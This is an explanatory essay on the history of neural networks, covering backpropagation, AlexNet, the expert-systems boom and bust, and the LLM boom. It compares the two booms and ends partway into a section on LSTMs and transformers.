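Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also issued their own account, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, as a report in September 1985, before it became a chapter of the PDP volumes. In their 1986 article, they cited LeCun but not Linnainmaa or Werbos.

The titles help explain why so few people noticed. In the 1970s, someone looking for a way to train a neural network had little reason to open an article on rounding errors. Students of AI were unlikely to be looking, because neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

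The 1986 article went beyond Linnainmaa's method for calculating how errors build up. In it, Rumelhart and colleagues showed that hidden units trained by backpropagation come to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying those features. They argued that this ability to create new features distinguished backpropagation from earlier methods such as the perceptron's learning rule. In the PDP chapter, they wrote that a network without hidden units has to rely on the coding provided by the outside world.

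People discovered backpropagation repeatedly, which is good evidence that the idea would not have stayed lost for long. If every copy of Linnainmaa's work had disappeared in 1971, the revival of the 1980s would probably have happened at about the same time. But backpropagation is an application of the chain rule, which every calculus student learns, so it was easier to rediscover than most ideas. There is also a selection effect, because a list of rediscoveries leaves out the ideas that nobody found again.

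Publishing an idea achieves little by itself. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's account and the one researchers adopted. The idea had no effect on neural networks until people who wanted to train them found it and had the means to try it. Part of the delay may have been reasonable, since a 1974 computer could not have trained a very impressive network. According to Cardon and colleagues, computers became cheap enough during the 1980s for researchers outside the well-funded symbolic laboratories to use them.

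### Early success

Sejnowski helped build NETtalk, a network with 18,000 connections that learned to turn written text into speech. At AT&T's Bell Labs, LeCun trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes, using 9,298 examples. His network used convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it could detect a feature, such as a short vertical line, wherever it appeared. Bell Labs also worked on special chips for neural networks. In 1996, after successful trials, the manufacturer NCR built the system into machines that read cheques.

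By the mid-1990s, many people no longer knew that neural networks were an old approach. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester University, helped to write a profile of its AI research group. The group's professor told him that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. Haigh was startled when he reread the profile as a historian. He writes that computer scientists of the mid-1990s thought neural networks were new and exciting, although those of the late 1970s had seen them as old and discredited.

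### Why they lost favour again

Cardon and colleagues write that neural networks fell out of favour for a second time between 1995 and 2007. Institutional support became very rare, conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and results remained limited.

In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton admit that backpropagation did not live up to its advocates' very high expectations in the 1980s. Networks with many layers should have given the most impressive results, but they proved very difficult to train. Many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was simply too hard. The three, who were writing with hindsight and had an interest in the answer, say this was a mistake and that the networks needed far more labelled data and computation.

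Researchers also had an attractive alternative. The support vector machine (SVM), which appeared in 1992, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If each example *i* has inputs **x**ᵢ and a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1, the machine looks for weights **w** and a constant *b* that

minimise ½‖**w**‖², subject to *y*ᵢ(**w** · **x**ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example.

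This problem is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so any low point is also the lowest. A user therefore knows that the program has found the best boundary of its kind, which backpropagation does not guarantee.

When no straight boundary separates the classes, as in exclusive-or, a support vector machine (SVM) can add coordinates, such as the product of the two inputs. A function called a kernel compares pairs of examples, which lets the SVM use very many extra coordinates without calculating each one.

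For small datasets, choosing an SVM was sensible because it worked very well and its users could prove things about it. A pioneer of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers would dismiss his papers by repeating that neural networks were not convex. LeCun came to call this attitude "convexitis". In 2007, NIPS, the main conference on neural networks and machine learning, rejected the remaining enthusiasts' papers, so they held their own meeting in a Vancouver hotel and provided transport for participants. LeCun gave a talk titled *Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?* He argued that if a method keeps working without a theoretical guarantee, the theory needs to change.

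SVMs were part of a wider move towards statistics. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, and leading AI researchers adopted probabilistic methods within a few years. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had already built speech recognition on statistics instead of rules about language, training its system partly on 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. By about 1992 statistical methods were mainstream in language processing. They drew attention away from neural networks, but they also got researchers used to the idea that a simple program with a lot of data can beat an elaborate one. This probably made the later return of neural networks easier.

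Many people also could not get the networks to work. "There were five laboratories in the world that knew how," a computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues, and his was not one of them. This is one anonymous recollection from 2018, but if he was right, a lack of know-how kept people away from neural networks even though anyone could read how backpropagation worked.

### Who kept going, and who paid

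The best-known researchers who kept working on neural networks were Hinton, who had moved to Toronto; LeCun, who went on to New York University; and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Cardon and colleagues say the group's only support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

CIFAR was clearly important, but it was not the field's only funder. Bell Labs had employed LeCun and Bengio while they developed the cheque reader. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, also developed new kinds of network in these years and published prominent results on image recognition in 2011 and 2012. Still, a few institutions in a few countries paid for most of the work that is now the foundation of AI. Members of the CIFAR group also had university posts, so they could continue with an unfashionable subject as long as they could put up with the rejections.

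### Deep networks in 2006

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, which had been difficult. They trained one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned regularities in the data, its outputs became the data for the second layer, and so on. They then used backpropagation to adjust the whole network, starting from weights that already captured something about the data. Hinton called networks with many layers "deep", in contrast to the "shallow" SVM.

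This work persuaded some people that deep networks could be trained at all, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues succeeded on images in 2012 without it. They started from random weights and skipped the training on unlabelled data, although they expected it to help. The 2006 method may have done more to bring researchers back than to solve the technical problem.

Faster hardware arrived soon afterwards. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, do many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. In 2009 researchers reported that running backpropagation on GPUs made training up to 70 times faster. That year Hinton began a summer project on speech recognition at Microsoft. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whose account Haigh repeats in Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students took a few months to match a system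 Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it on Android phones.

### AlexNet

The result that changed computer vision came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A team led by Fei-Fei Li gathered the pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The collection grew to over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, whereas earlier collections typically had tens of thousands. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories, for training. Its main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

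Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Of its eight layers of trained weights, the first five were convolutional, and in the last three every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before. Convolution made the network feasible by reducing the number of weights it needed. The first layer applied 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 weights (one set for each of the three colours), for a total of about 35,000. If each of that layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would have needed about 44 billion weights.

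The whole network had 60 million weights, enough to overfit, which means learning the peculiarities of the training images instead of what distinguishes the categories. The team used two main remedies:

- They trained on random 224 × 224 patches of each 256 × 256 image, and on mirror images of the patches. This multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, although the new ones were very similar to each other.
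- In two of the last three layers, they switched off each unit with a probability of one half every time they showed the network an image. A unit could then not rely on any particular other unit, so it had to learn something useful in many combinations. This is called dropout. During testing, all the units were active, with their outputs halved.

Training took five to six days on two GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too large to fit on one, so the team put half of it on each, and the GPUs exchanged data only at certain layers.

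| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of those five and two more that had first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, but that result relied on pictures from outside the contest's training set. Its 16.4% result is therefore the better measure of the method, and it still beat the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers that used features designed by people, by almost ten points. On the 2010 version of the contest, where the team could test more freely, AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published result. People recalling the story tend to mix up the two years. One witness told Cardon and colleagues that AlexNet had won in 2012 with 17%.

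### How much of AlexNet was new?

Very little of AlexNet was entirely new, and the parts that were had small measured effects.

| Part | Age in 2012 | Effect reported by Krizhevsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Known since 1970, popular since 1986 | Trained every layer |
| Convolutional layers | In use since the 1980s | Removing a middle layer cost about 2 points of accuracy on the first guess |
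| Units that output max(0, *z*) | A few years old | A smaller network learned six times faster than with an older kind of unit |
| Dropout | New that year, from the same group | Without it, the network overfitted substantially |
| Training on GPUs | About three years old | Made a network of this size practical |
| ImageNet | Three years old | Supplied 1.2 million training images |
| Splitting the network across two GPUs | New in this form | Top-5 error fell by 1.2 points compared with a network with half as many filters on one GPU |
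| Scaling each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours | New, but similar to a method from 2009 | Top-5 error fell by 1.2 points |

Rectified linear units, which output max(0, *z*), address one of the weaknesses of backpropagation. The function has a slope of 1 whenever *z* is positive, so an active unit does not shrink the correction that passes back through it. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

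According to the researcher who described the 2012 announcement to Cardon and colleagues, Li asked LeCun whether these models were different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He exaggerated, since without dropout and the new units the network would have been worse and much slower to train. But the winners largely agreed with him. In an epilogue to the reprint, they gave much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over many years, and called Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

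The paper does not establish how much each part contributed, because it does not report training a network from the 1980s on ImageNet with modern GPUs. However, all the team's experiments suggested that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results. SVMs stood to gain less, because a straightforward SVM with a kernel compares every training example with every other, so twenty times as many examples require four hundred times as many comparisons. By 2012, datasets had also grown beyond the small sizes at which SVMs had their greatest advantages.

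AlexNet also made the approach much easier to copy. The team had adjusted the learning rate (the size of each correction) by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the network stopped improving on images set aside for checking. Until then, only a few laboratories had this kind of know-how. The team published its code and settings, so other groups could start from a network that already worked.

Computer vision researchers had been slow to accept neural networks until then. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around this time the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Over the next year or two, the field switched to deep networks. By 2015 larger networks and better hardware had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

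### Did the return really happen in 2012?

The most systematic evidence on timing comes from Cardon and colleagues, who counted citations. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and built a symbolic collection of 65,522 publications that mentioned terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" or "logic programming", and a connectionist collection of 106,278 that mentioned terms such as "perceptron", "artificial neural network" or "deep learning". They compared how many works each collection cited from different periods between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the total number of publications in the database.

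Connectionism was ahead in the early years, when cybernetics researchers were studying the first mathematical models of neurons. Symbolic AI overtook it in the 1960s and stayed ahead until the early 1990s. Connectionism became clearly dominant again in the mid-1990s, more than fifteen years before AlexNet.

This is hard to reconcile with a sudden return in 2012 and with the paper's own account, in which neural networks entered their worst years in 1995. The method explains some of the conflict. The graph starts in 1935, long before most of the search terms existed, so it seems to order works by when they were published, not when they were cited. If so, it partly reflects what later researchers found useful. A 1997 article on neural networks that hardly anyone read at the time would still count if deep learning researchers cited it in 2016, and the collection includes several years of publications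 from the boom after 2012.

The study also compares only two approaches. Connectionism could have pulled ahead just because symbolic AI shrank, as it did after the market for expert systems collapsed. Neither list of search terms includes support vector machines or Bayesian networks, so the study can show neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s but not losing to the statistical methods that machine learning researchers preferred at the time.

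Neural networks did partly recover in the 1990s. By the middle of the decade, students at Manchester were learning about them in ordinary AI courses, and in 1995 the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covered them in one of its 27 chapters. Engineers were using them to read cheques. Many of the people involved preferred to say they worked on machine learning, because the label "artificial intelligence" had lost its appeal. Neural networks thus had a place in teaching, engineering and the published literature well before 2012, but the most prestigious conferences in machine learning and computer vision still treated them as outdated. After AlexNet, researchers in those fields changed their minds, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu put deep networks into wide use.

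## What became of expert systems, and could large language models go the same way?

While a few researchers were reviving neural networks in the 1980s, companies that wanted AI mostly bought expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The market for expert systems collapsed around the end of the decade, even though some were doing useful work every day, so a lack of results cannot fully explain the collapse. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now at the centre of a much bigger boom. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

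### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge is a list of rules, each with some conditions and a conclusion. A working memory holds the facts of the current case. The program, called the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts and draws conclusions. It contains nothing specific to medicine or machinery, so the same program can run on rules about either.

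For example, an expert system for cars might have these three rules:

1. If the car does not start and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and five years old or less, recharge it.

In forward chaining, the program starts from the facts. Suppose the car does not start, its headlights are dim and its battery is seven years old. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its working memory. Now rule 2 matches too, and the program recommends a new battery. Nothing else matches, so it stops.

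In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that support it. To find out whether the car needs a new battery, it looks up rule 2, which requires a flat battery that is more than five years old. Rule 1 can establish that the battery is flat, so the program asks the driver whether the car starts and whether the headlights are dim. Then it asks how old the battery is. It never needs rule 3. Backward chaining suits diagnosis because the program asks only the questions that bear on the conclusion it is checking. Mycin, a system for diagnosing blood infections, worked this way.

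Either way, the program can list the rules it used, so a person can check its reasoning. But if the car has run out of fuel and its headlights are covered in mud, the program will still recommend a new battery, because none of its rules cover fuel or mud. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) observed that systems like Mycin focused sharply on a single task and often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. Researchers called this weakness brittleness.

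### R1, the famous success

The most celebrated expert system was R1, a rule-based program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built to configure VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which renamed it XCON. Customers chose from a wide range of parts, and many orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that did not work together. Before R1, technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production, and DEC had failed several times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

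McDermott (1980), in *R1*, described how the program R1 took a customer's computer order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams that showed a technician where everything went. A typical computer had about 90 components, and R1 had descriptions of 420. One of its rules was, roughly, to connect a two-port disk drive to two controllers if the drive had none yet and two suitable ones were free.

R1 used forward chaining. At each step it found all the rules that matched the partly finished configuration and applied one. An average order took 1,056 steps and two and a half minutes of computing time. R1 seldom had to undo a step, because its rules were strict enough that nearly every step they allowed was part of a correct solution. The main exception was ordering the modules along one of the computer's internal connections, where R1 sometimes had to try several arrangements.

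McDermott began by taking five or six days of lessons from DEC's specialists and reading two manuals. After four months R1 had fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers and could handle only the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing R1's output to experts. When they found a mistake, he looked for the rule responsible and either corrected it or split it into two rules for different situations. By June 1980 R1 had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration.

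In late 1979 six experts examined the work of R1, also called XCON, on 50 orders and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly. New orders would have been a better test, and DEC soon supplied many. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and people estimated that it saved DEC $25 million a year. DEC itself claimed that R1 and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

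### The boom of the 1980s

Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems told the story of XCON. Companies liked the idea of replacing scarce, expensive experts with a package of rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose group had built Mycin, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement. His group had also removed Mycin's medical rules, leaving a reusable "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own subject.

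A new trade, knowledge engineering, grew up around these shells. Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules, tested the rules on sample cases and went back to the experts about the mistakes. New firms sold the shells and the engineers' services. Other companies, including two that came out of MIT and large ones such as Texas Instruments, sold Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to efficiently run programs in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research.

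Governments added to the boom. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation Project, which included work on computers that could understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Washington spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle. Britain and the European Community started programmes too.

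Some researchers were uneasy. At a 1984 conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the Pentagon's vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every startup collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to get funding. People were already calling such a collapse an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

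### Why companies gave up

The rules were expensive to keep up to date. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes DEC's experience after Carnegie Mellon delivered about 750 rules in 1980. Most of the engineers who took over were not AI specialists, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain the system on their own. DEC later set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit called the project a success but thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

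The work kept growing because DEC kept changing its products. The system had 2,500 rules when Polit wrote in the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is around 60 changes a week, and a change to one rule could affect what others did. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

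DEC could afford this because it configured thousands of valuable orders, but most companies could not. They had bought software to reduce their dependence on experts, then found they had to hire a different kind of expert to maintain it, when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These also came out of research laboratories around the same time and reached the market through startups, but they became standard business equipment, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful companies by selling them.

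*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the 1980s with the LLM boom, adds that the product itself was a problem. Customers wanted a finished system for their own industry, but an empty shell contained no knowledge, and collecting that knowledge was most of the cost of an expert system. Even a good system often did only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would not have saved doctors much work.

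Lisp machines failed because they could not keep up with general-purpose workstations, which companies such as Sun and Apollo sold to far more customers. Programmers also moved AI software into other languages. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, co-wrote a textbook on Lisp in 1981 and published textbooks on C, C++, Java and Smalltalk in the 1990s.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames the whole crash on hardware, saying that expert systems needed specialised machines and could not compete with cheap desktop computers. This explains the end of Lisp machines better than the end of expert systems. Expert-system shells soon ran on ordinary personal computers, which should have made expert systems cheaper and more popular, but the rules still cost just as much to write and maintain.

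Public funding also shrank. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of budget cuts, and moved its computing research towards numerical calculation. Haigh thinks that Drew McDermott's worst case had come true by the end of the decade. In a large collection of English books, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and both fell steeply in the 1990s. Haigh cautions that the decline may have been limited to the United States and Britain, because AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

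### What survived

Rule-based reasoning survived by becoming part of other software. Oracle and other database systems added rule processing, according to Senator. Companies already kept their records in databases, so rules were more useful there than in a separate AI program. NASA's CLIPS, a tool for building rule-based programs, drew on a commercial shell from the expert-systems boom.

Symbolic methods also continued to reach the market under other names. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, described a system at AT&T that configured telephone equipment, as XCON had configured computers. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The engineers described each product in a structured language that could detect contradictions automatically, instead of relying mainly on separate rules.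 Researchers had worked on languages of this family since 1975, but Wright and colleagues knew of no earlier successful product that used one. A manually prepared specification for one product had usually taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, while the new system could deliver a valid order at the push of a button. AT&T therefore built a better configurator several years into the AI winter, guided by DEC's difficulties.

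The firms did not survive, although they lasted longer than the word "collapse" suggests. Senator traces four of the best known:

| Firm | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Group | The British firm Logica bought it in 1998 |
| Inference Corporation | A buyer acquired it in 1999 |
| Teknowledge | It spun off its government business, which Lockheed Martin later acquired, and closed between 2007 and 2010 |
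| Intellicorp | It moved its shell to personal computers and sold its assets in 2019 |

Knowledge engineering lost most of its specialist employers when these firms and others like them closed or turned to different work. Some of the skill must have moved into ordinary software development, but few people could still make a career of interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules.

Most of the rules became useless. If half of DEC's rules changed each year, and every rule was equally likely to change, only about 3 per cent would be unchanged after five years. In practice some rules probably changed repeatedly and others not at all, but even a complete copy of XCON from 1987 would be of little use to anyone who does not sell VAX computers. Programs from the period can also be lost. At a meeting of expert system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the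 organiser asked the founders to donate their early products for preservation. The museum's chairman said he had found the original source code of one famous IBM program in his attic, and that not even IBM had a copy.

Cyc, the most ambitious symbolic project, is still running. Doug Lenat started it in the early 1980s to give a computer everyday common sense, so that it could eventually learn the rest by reading. He expected this to take about 2,000 person-years. A private company took over the project in 1994. By 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum, Cyc had 24.5 million rules, about 4,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987, but it was nowhere near general intelligence. Haigh suggests this was partly because nobody could make such a large body of knowledge consistent. Cyc is good evidence that adding rules alone would not have rescued the approach.

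The titles of conference papers suggest that researchers lost interest in expert systems before users did. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at a conference that began in 1989 and, until 1997, accepted only AI systems in actual use. The words "expert" and "knowledge" appeared 12 times in 30 titles in 1989, 11 times in 16 titles in 1993 and five times in 18 titles in 1996. In the same years, expert systems vanished from the titles at the main research conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The numbers are small, and a project can change its name without changing its methods, but companies were evidently still reporting new expert systems several years after the crash.

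### How similar is the LLM boom?

Senator found that one paper at the 2022 AAAI conference mentioned LLMs in its title, followed by two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title. AAAI conferences are much larger now, so these counts exaggerate the difference, but the conference has not grown fast enough to explain the rise since 2023. At the 2025 conference for systems in use, four of nine papers mentioned LLMs in their titles.

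Investment is also much larger now. Estimated investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to figures Senator takes from Stanford's AI Index, though this covers all of AI, not only LLMs.

Senator suggests three ways a boom can end:

- Disillusionment: the technology does not meet inflated expectations, funding dries up, and researchers avoid the name. He thinks this happened to expert systems.
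- Realism: the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- Explosion: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

He hopes for realism and considers it much the most likely, but he does not rule out an explosion.

The endings listed above overlap. Investors in expert systems were disillusioned, but rule processing inside a database is what Senator means by realism. The internet changed the world even though many early investors lost their money around 2000. So a crash in AI shares or startups would be weak evidence of whether people will still be using LLMs ten years later.

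Some of the problems that ended the expert systems boom also apply to LLMs. Both kinds of system depend on costly specialists, can give confident wrong answers outside the area they handle well, and are often most useful as a small part of a larger program. Senator also cites the MIT NANDA project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. This seems very similar to the 1980s, but as he says of expert systems, AI projects also fail for the same non-technical reasons as other software projects.

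Expert systems and LLMs differ most in how they acquire knowledge. A knowledge engineer had to write each rule of an expert system and rewrite it when the facts changed. An LLM learns from existing text, so one training run can cover medicine, law and car repair. Its knowledge is harder to inspect and may be wrong. Developers still have to keep their models current, but they do not need a team like DEC's for every subject, which removes the cost that did most to make expert systems unprofitable. Customers also do not have to start with an empty shell.

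The hardware comparison is also weaker than it looks. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, and mass-produced computers overtook them. The chips that run LLMs have so far benefited from mass production. They come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside ordinary computing equipment. But the companies buying these chips have to earn back far more money than anyone spent on Lisp machines.

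### The critics and the record

Some of the best-known critics of LLMs argue that they cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as broadly as people do. In a 2024 podcast interview, François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set back progress towards it by five to ten years, because LLMs were taking money away from other approaches (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Yann LeCun, one of the people who kept neural networks going when they were out of favour, has called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026).

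Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI, to measure whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles instead of relying on what it has seen before. Afifi-Sabet's claim that no LLM has come close to mastering it is out of date. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. The third version, which humans can solve completely, came out in March 2026, when the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent on it in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

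These results contradict any prediction that systems built on LLMs would keep scoring poorly on ARC-AGI. They do not refute Chollet's whole position, because he accepted in 2024 that LLMs could become more powerful, autonomous and useful. He could also argue that the gains came from what developers have added to LLMs, including symbolic programs in some systems. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But critics who call LLMs a dead end now need different evidence, because low scores on ARC-AGI used to be the best evidence for that view.

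LeCun's statement is hard to test because it is recent and has no deadline. Chollet's claim about a delay of five to ten years is even harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. A dominant approach plausibly deprives its rivals of resources, as symbolic AI did around 1970. If so, the lack of a strong alternative to LLMs today is only weak evidence that no alternative would work.

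Even if both critics are right about AGI, companies may keep using LLMs. Expert systems did not lose their customers because they fell short of general intelligence. They lost them because most customers did not get enough value for what they spent, and on that question the business figures are more relevant than the benchmarks:

- Revenue: Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen to that level from $6 billion in 2024.
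- Capital spending: Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025.
- Adoption: McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A year earlier it was 27 per cent. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat at 37 per cent.

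Of these, capital spending is the weakest evidence that LLMs will last, because it reflects investors' expectations, which were also high in 1985. Revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers, though expert system firms had paying customers too. The closest parallel to the 1980s is that the share of companies with higher or lower earnings from AI has stayed flat. If companies keep expanding their use of AI for several more years without any effect on earnings, some will probably cut back, as buyers of expert systems did.

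### What would count as decline?

People who predict the end of LLMs may mean that investment will fall, that a better method will replace them, or that AI systems will become less capable. The history of expert systems helps distinguish these predictions.

| | What happened in the 1980s and 1990s | What would show it for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Investment falls | Startups lost their market and DARPA cut its programmes, while some systems kept working | Lower capital spending, revenue and hiring, with existing models performing as well as before |
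| A better method takes over | General-purpose workstations replaced Lisp machines | A different kind of system does the same tasks better or more cheaply, and developers switch to it |
| Capability falls | Little sign of it overall, since AT&T could build a new configurator in 1993 | The best system anyone can still run does worse on a fixed set of tasks than an earlier one did |

A fall in investment is the easiest kind of decline to imagine. Higher interest rates, a recession or disappointing profits could each cause one without any technical failure. A fall would not by itself show that companies had lost confidence in LLMs, since a company might also spend less for a while if it paused training for safety reasons.

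LLMs could be replaced even while total investment in AI keeps rising. Deciding what counts as a different method would be difficult. If the successor to LLMs is another large neural network that learns from text by backpropagation, developers will have changed the design but kept most of the ideas, the chips and the skills. A system that did not rely on trained networks would be a much bigger break, comparable to the move from symbolic AI to deep learning.

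A general fall in capability is the least likely of the three, at least from commercial causes. Expert system customers had to keep paying people to rewrite the rules, or the systems soon gave wrong answers. An LLM also goes out of date as the world changes, but it still works for mathematics, translation and most programming, and anyone with a copy of its weights and suitable chips can run it. When a company withdraws a model, its customers lose access, but the capability is lost only if nobody can run that model or an equally good one.

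## Which dropped ideas are in use again today, and are they the same ideas?

Recurrent networks and symbolic methods are both back in use in leading AI systems. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time. Transformers, the networks behind today's LLMs, replaced them after 2017, but some of the largest open models of 2026 combine the two. Developers also now use symbolic programs such as proof checkers alongside LLMs and to help train them. Only part of each approach has returned, so it is debatable whether these are revivals of old ideas or new ideas that resemble them.

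### The LSTM

A recurrent network keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the input so far, and updates it with each new item. This suits text, which can be any length, but it makes training difficult. To correct a mistake at the end of a 100-word passage, backpropagation must pass the correction back through 100 steps, as if the network had 100 layers, and the correction usually shrinks to almost nothing on the way.

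Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory (LSTM). At step *t*, an LSTM updates its memory, called the cell state, as follows:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *c̃*ₜ

Here *c̃*ₜ is the new information that could be added to the memory. The forget gate *f*ₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate *i*ₜ sets how much of the new information to add. Both are between 0 and 1. An output gate then controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives as the output *h*ₜ. The network learns to set the gates from the current item, *x*ₜ, and its previous output, *h*ₜ₋₁.

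Each step back along the cell state multiplies a correction only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of the correction is left after 100 steps. An LSTM can therefore learn to retain a fact over many steps, such as whether the subject of a sentence was plural.

By the mid-2010s, recurrent networks such as the LSTM and a simpler version from 2014, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), were standard tools for machine translation. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) says that recurrent networks dominated sequence modelling for two decades before transformers. This somewhat overstates their dominance, because for much of that time most researchers in language processing used statistical methods without neural networks.

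### Why transformers took over

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instead of keeping a running summary, it uses a procedure called attention. For each token, it measures how relevant every earlier token is and averages their information, weighted by relevance. During training the whole text is known in advance, so a GPU can make all these comparisons at once.

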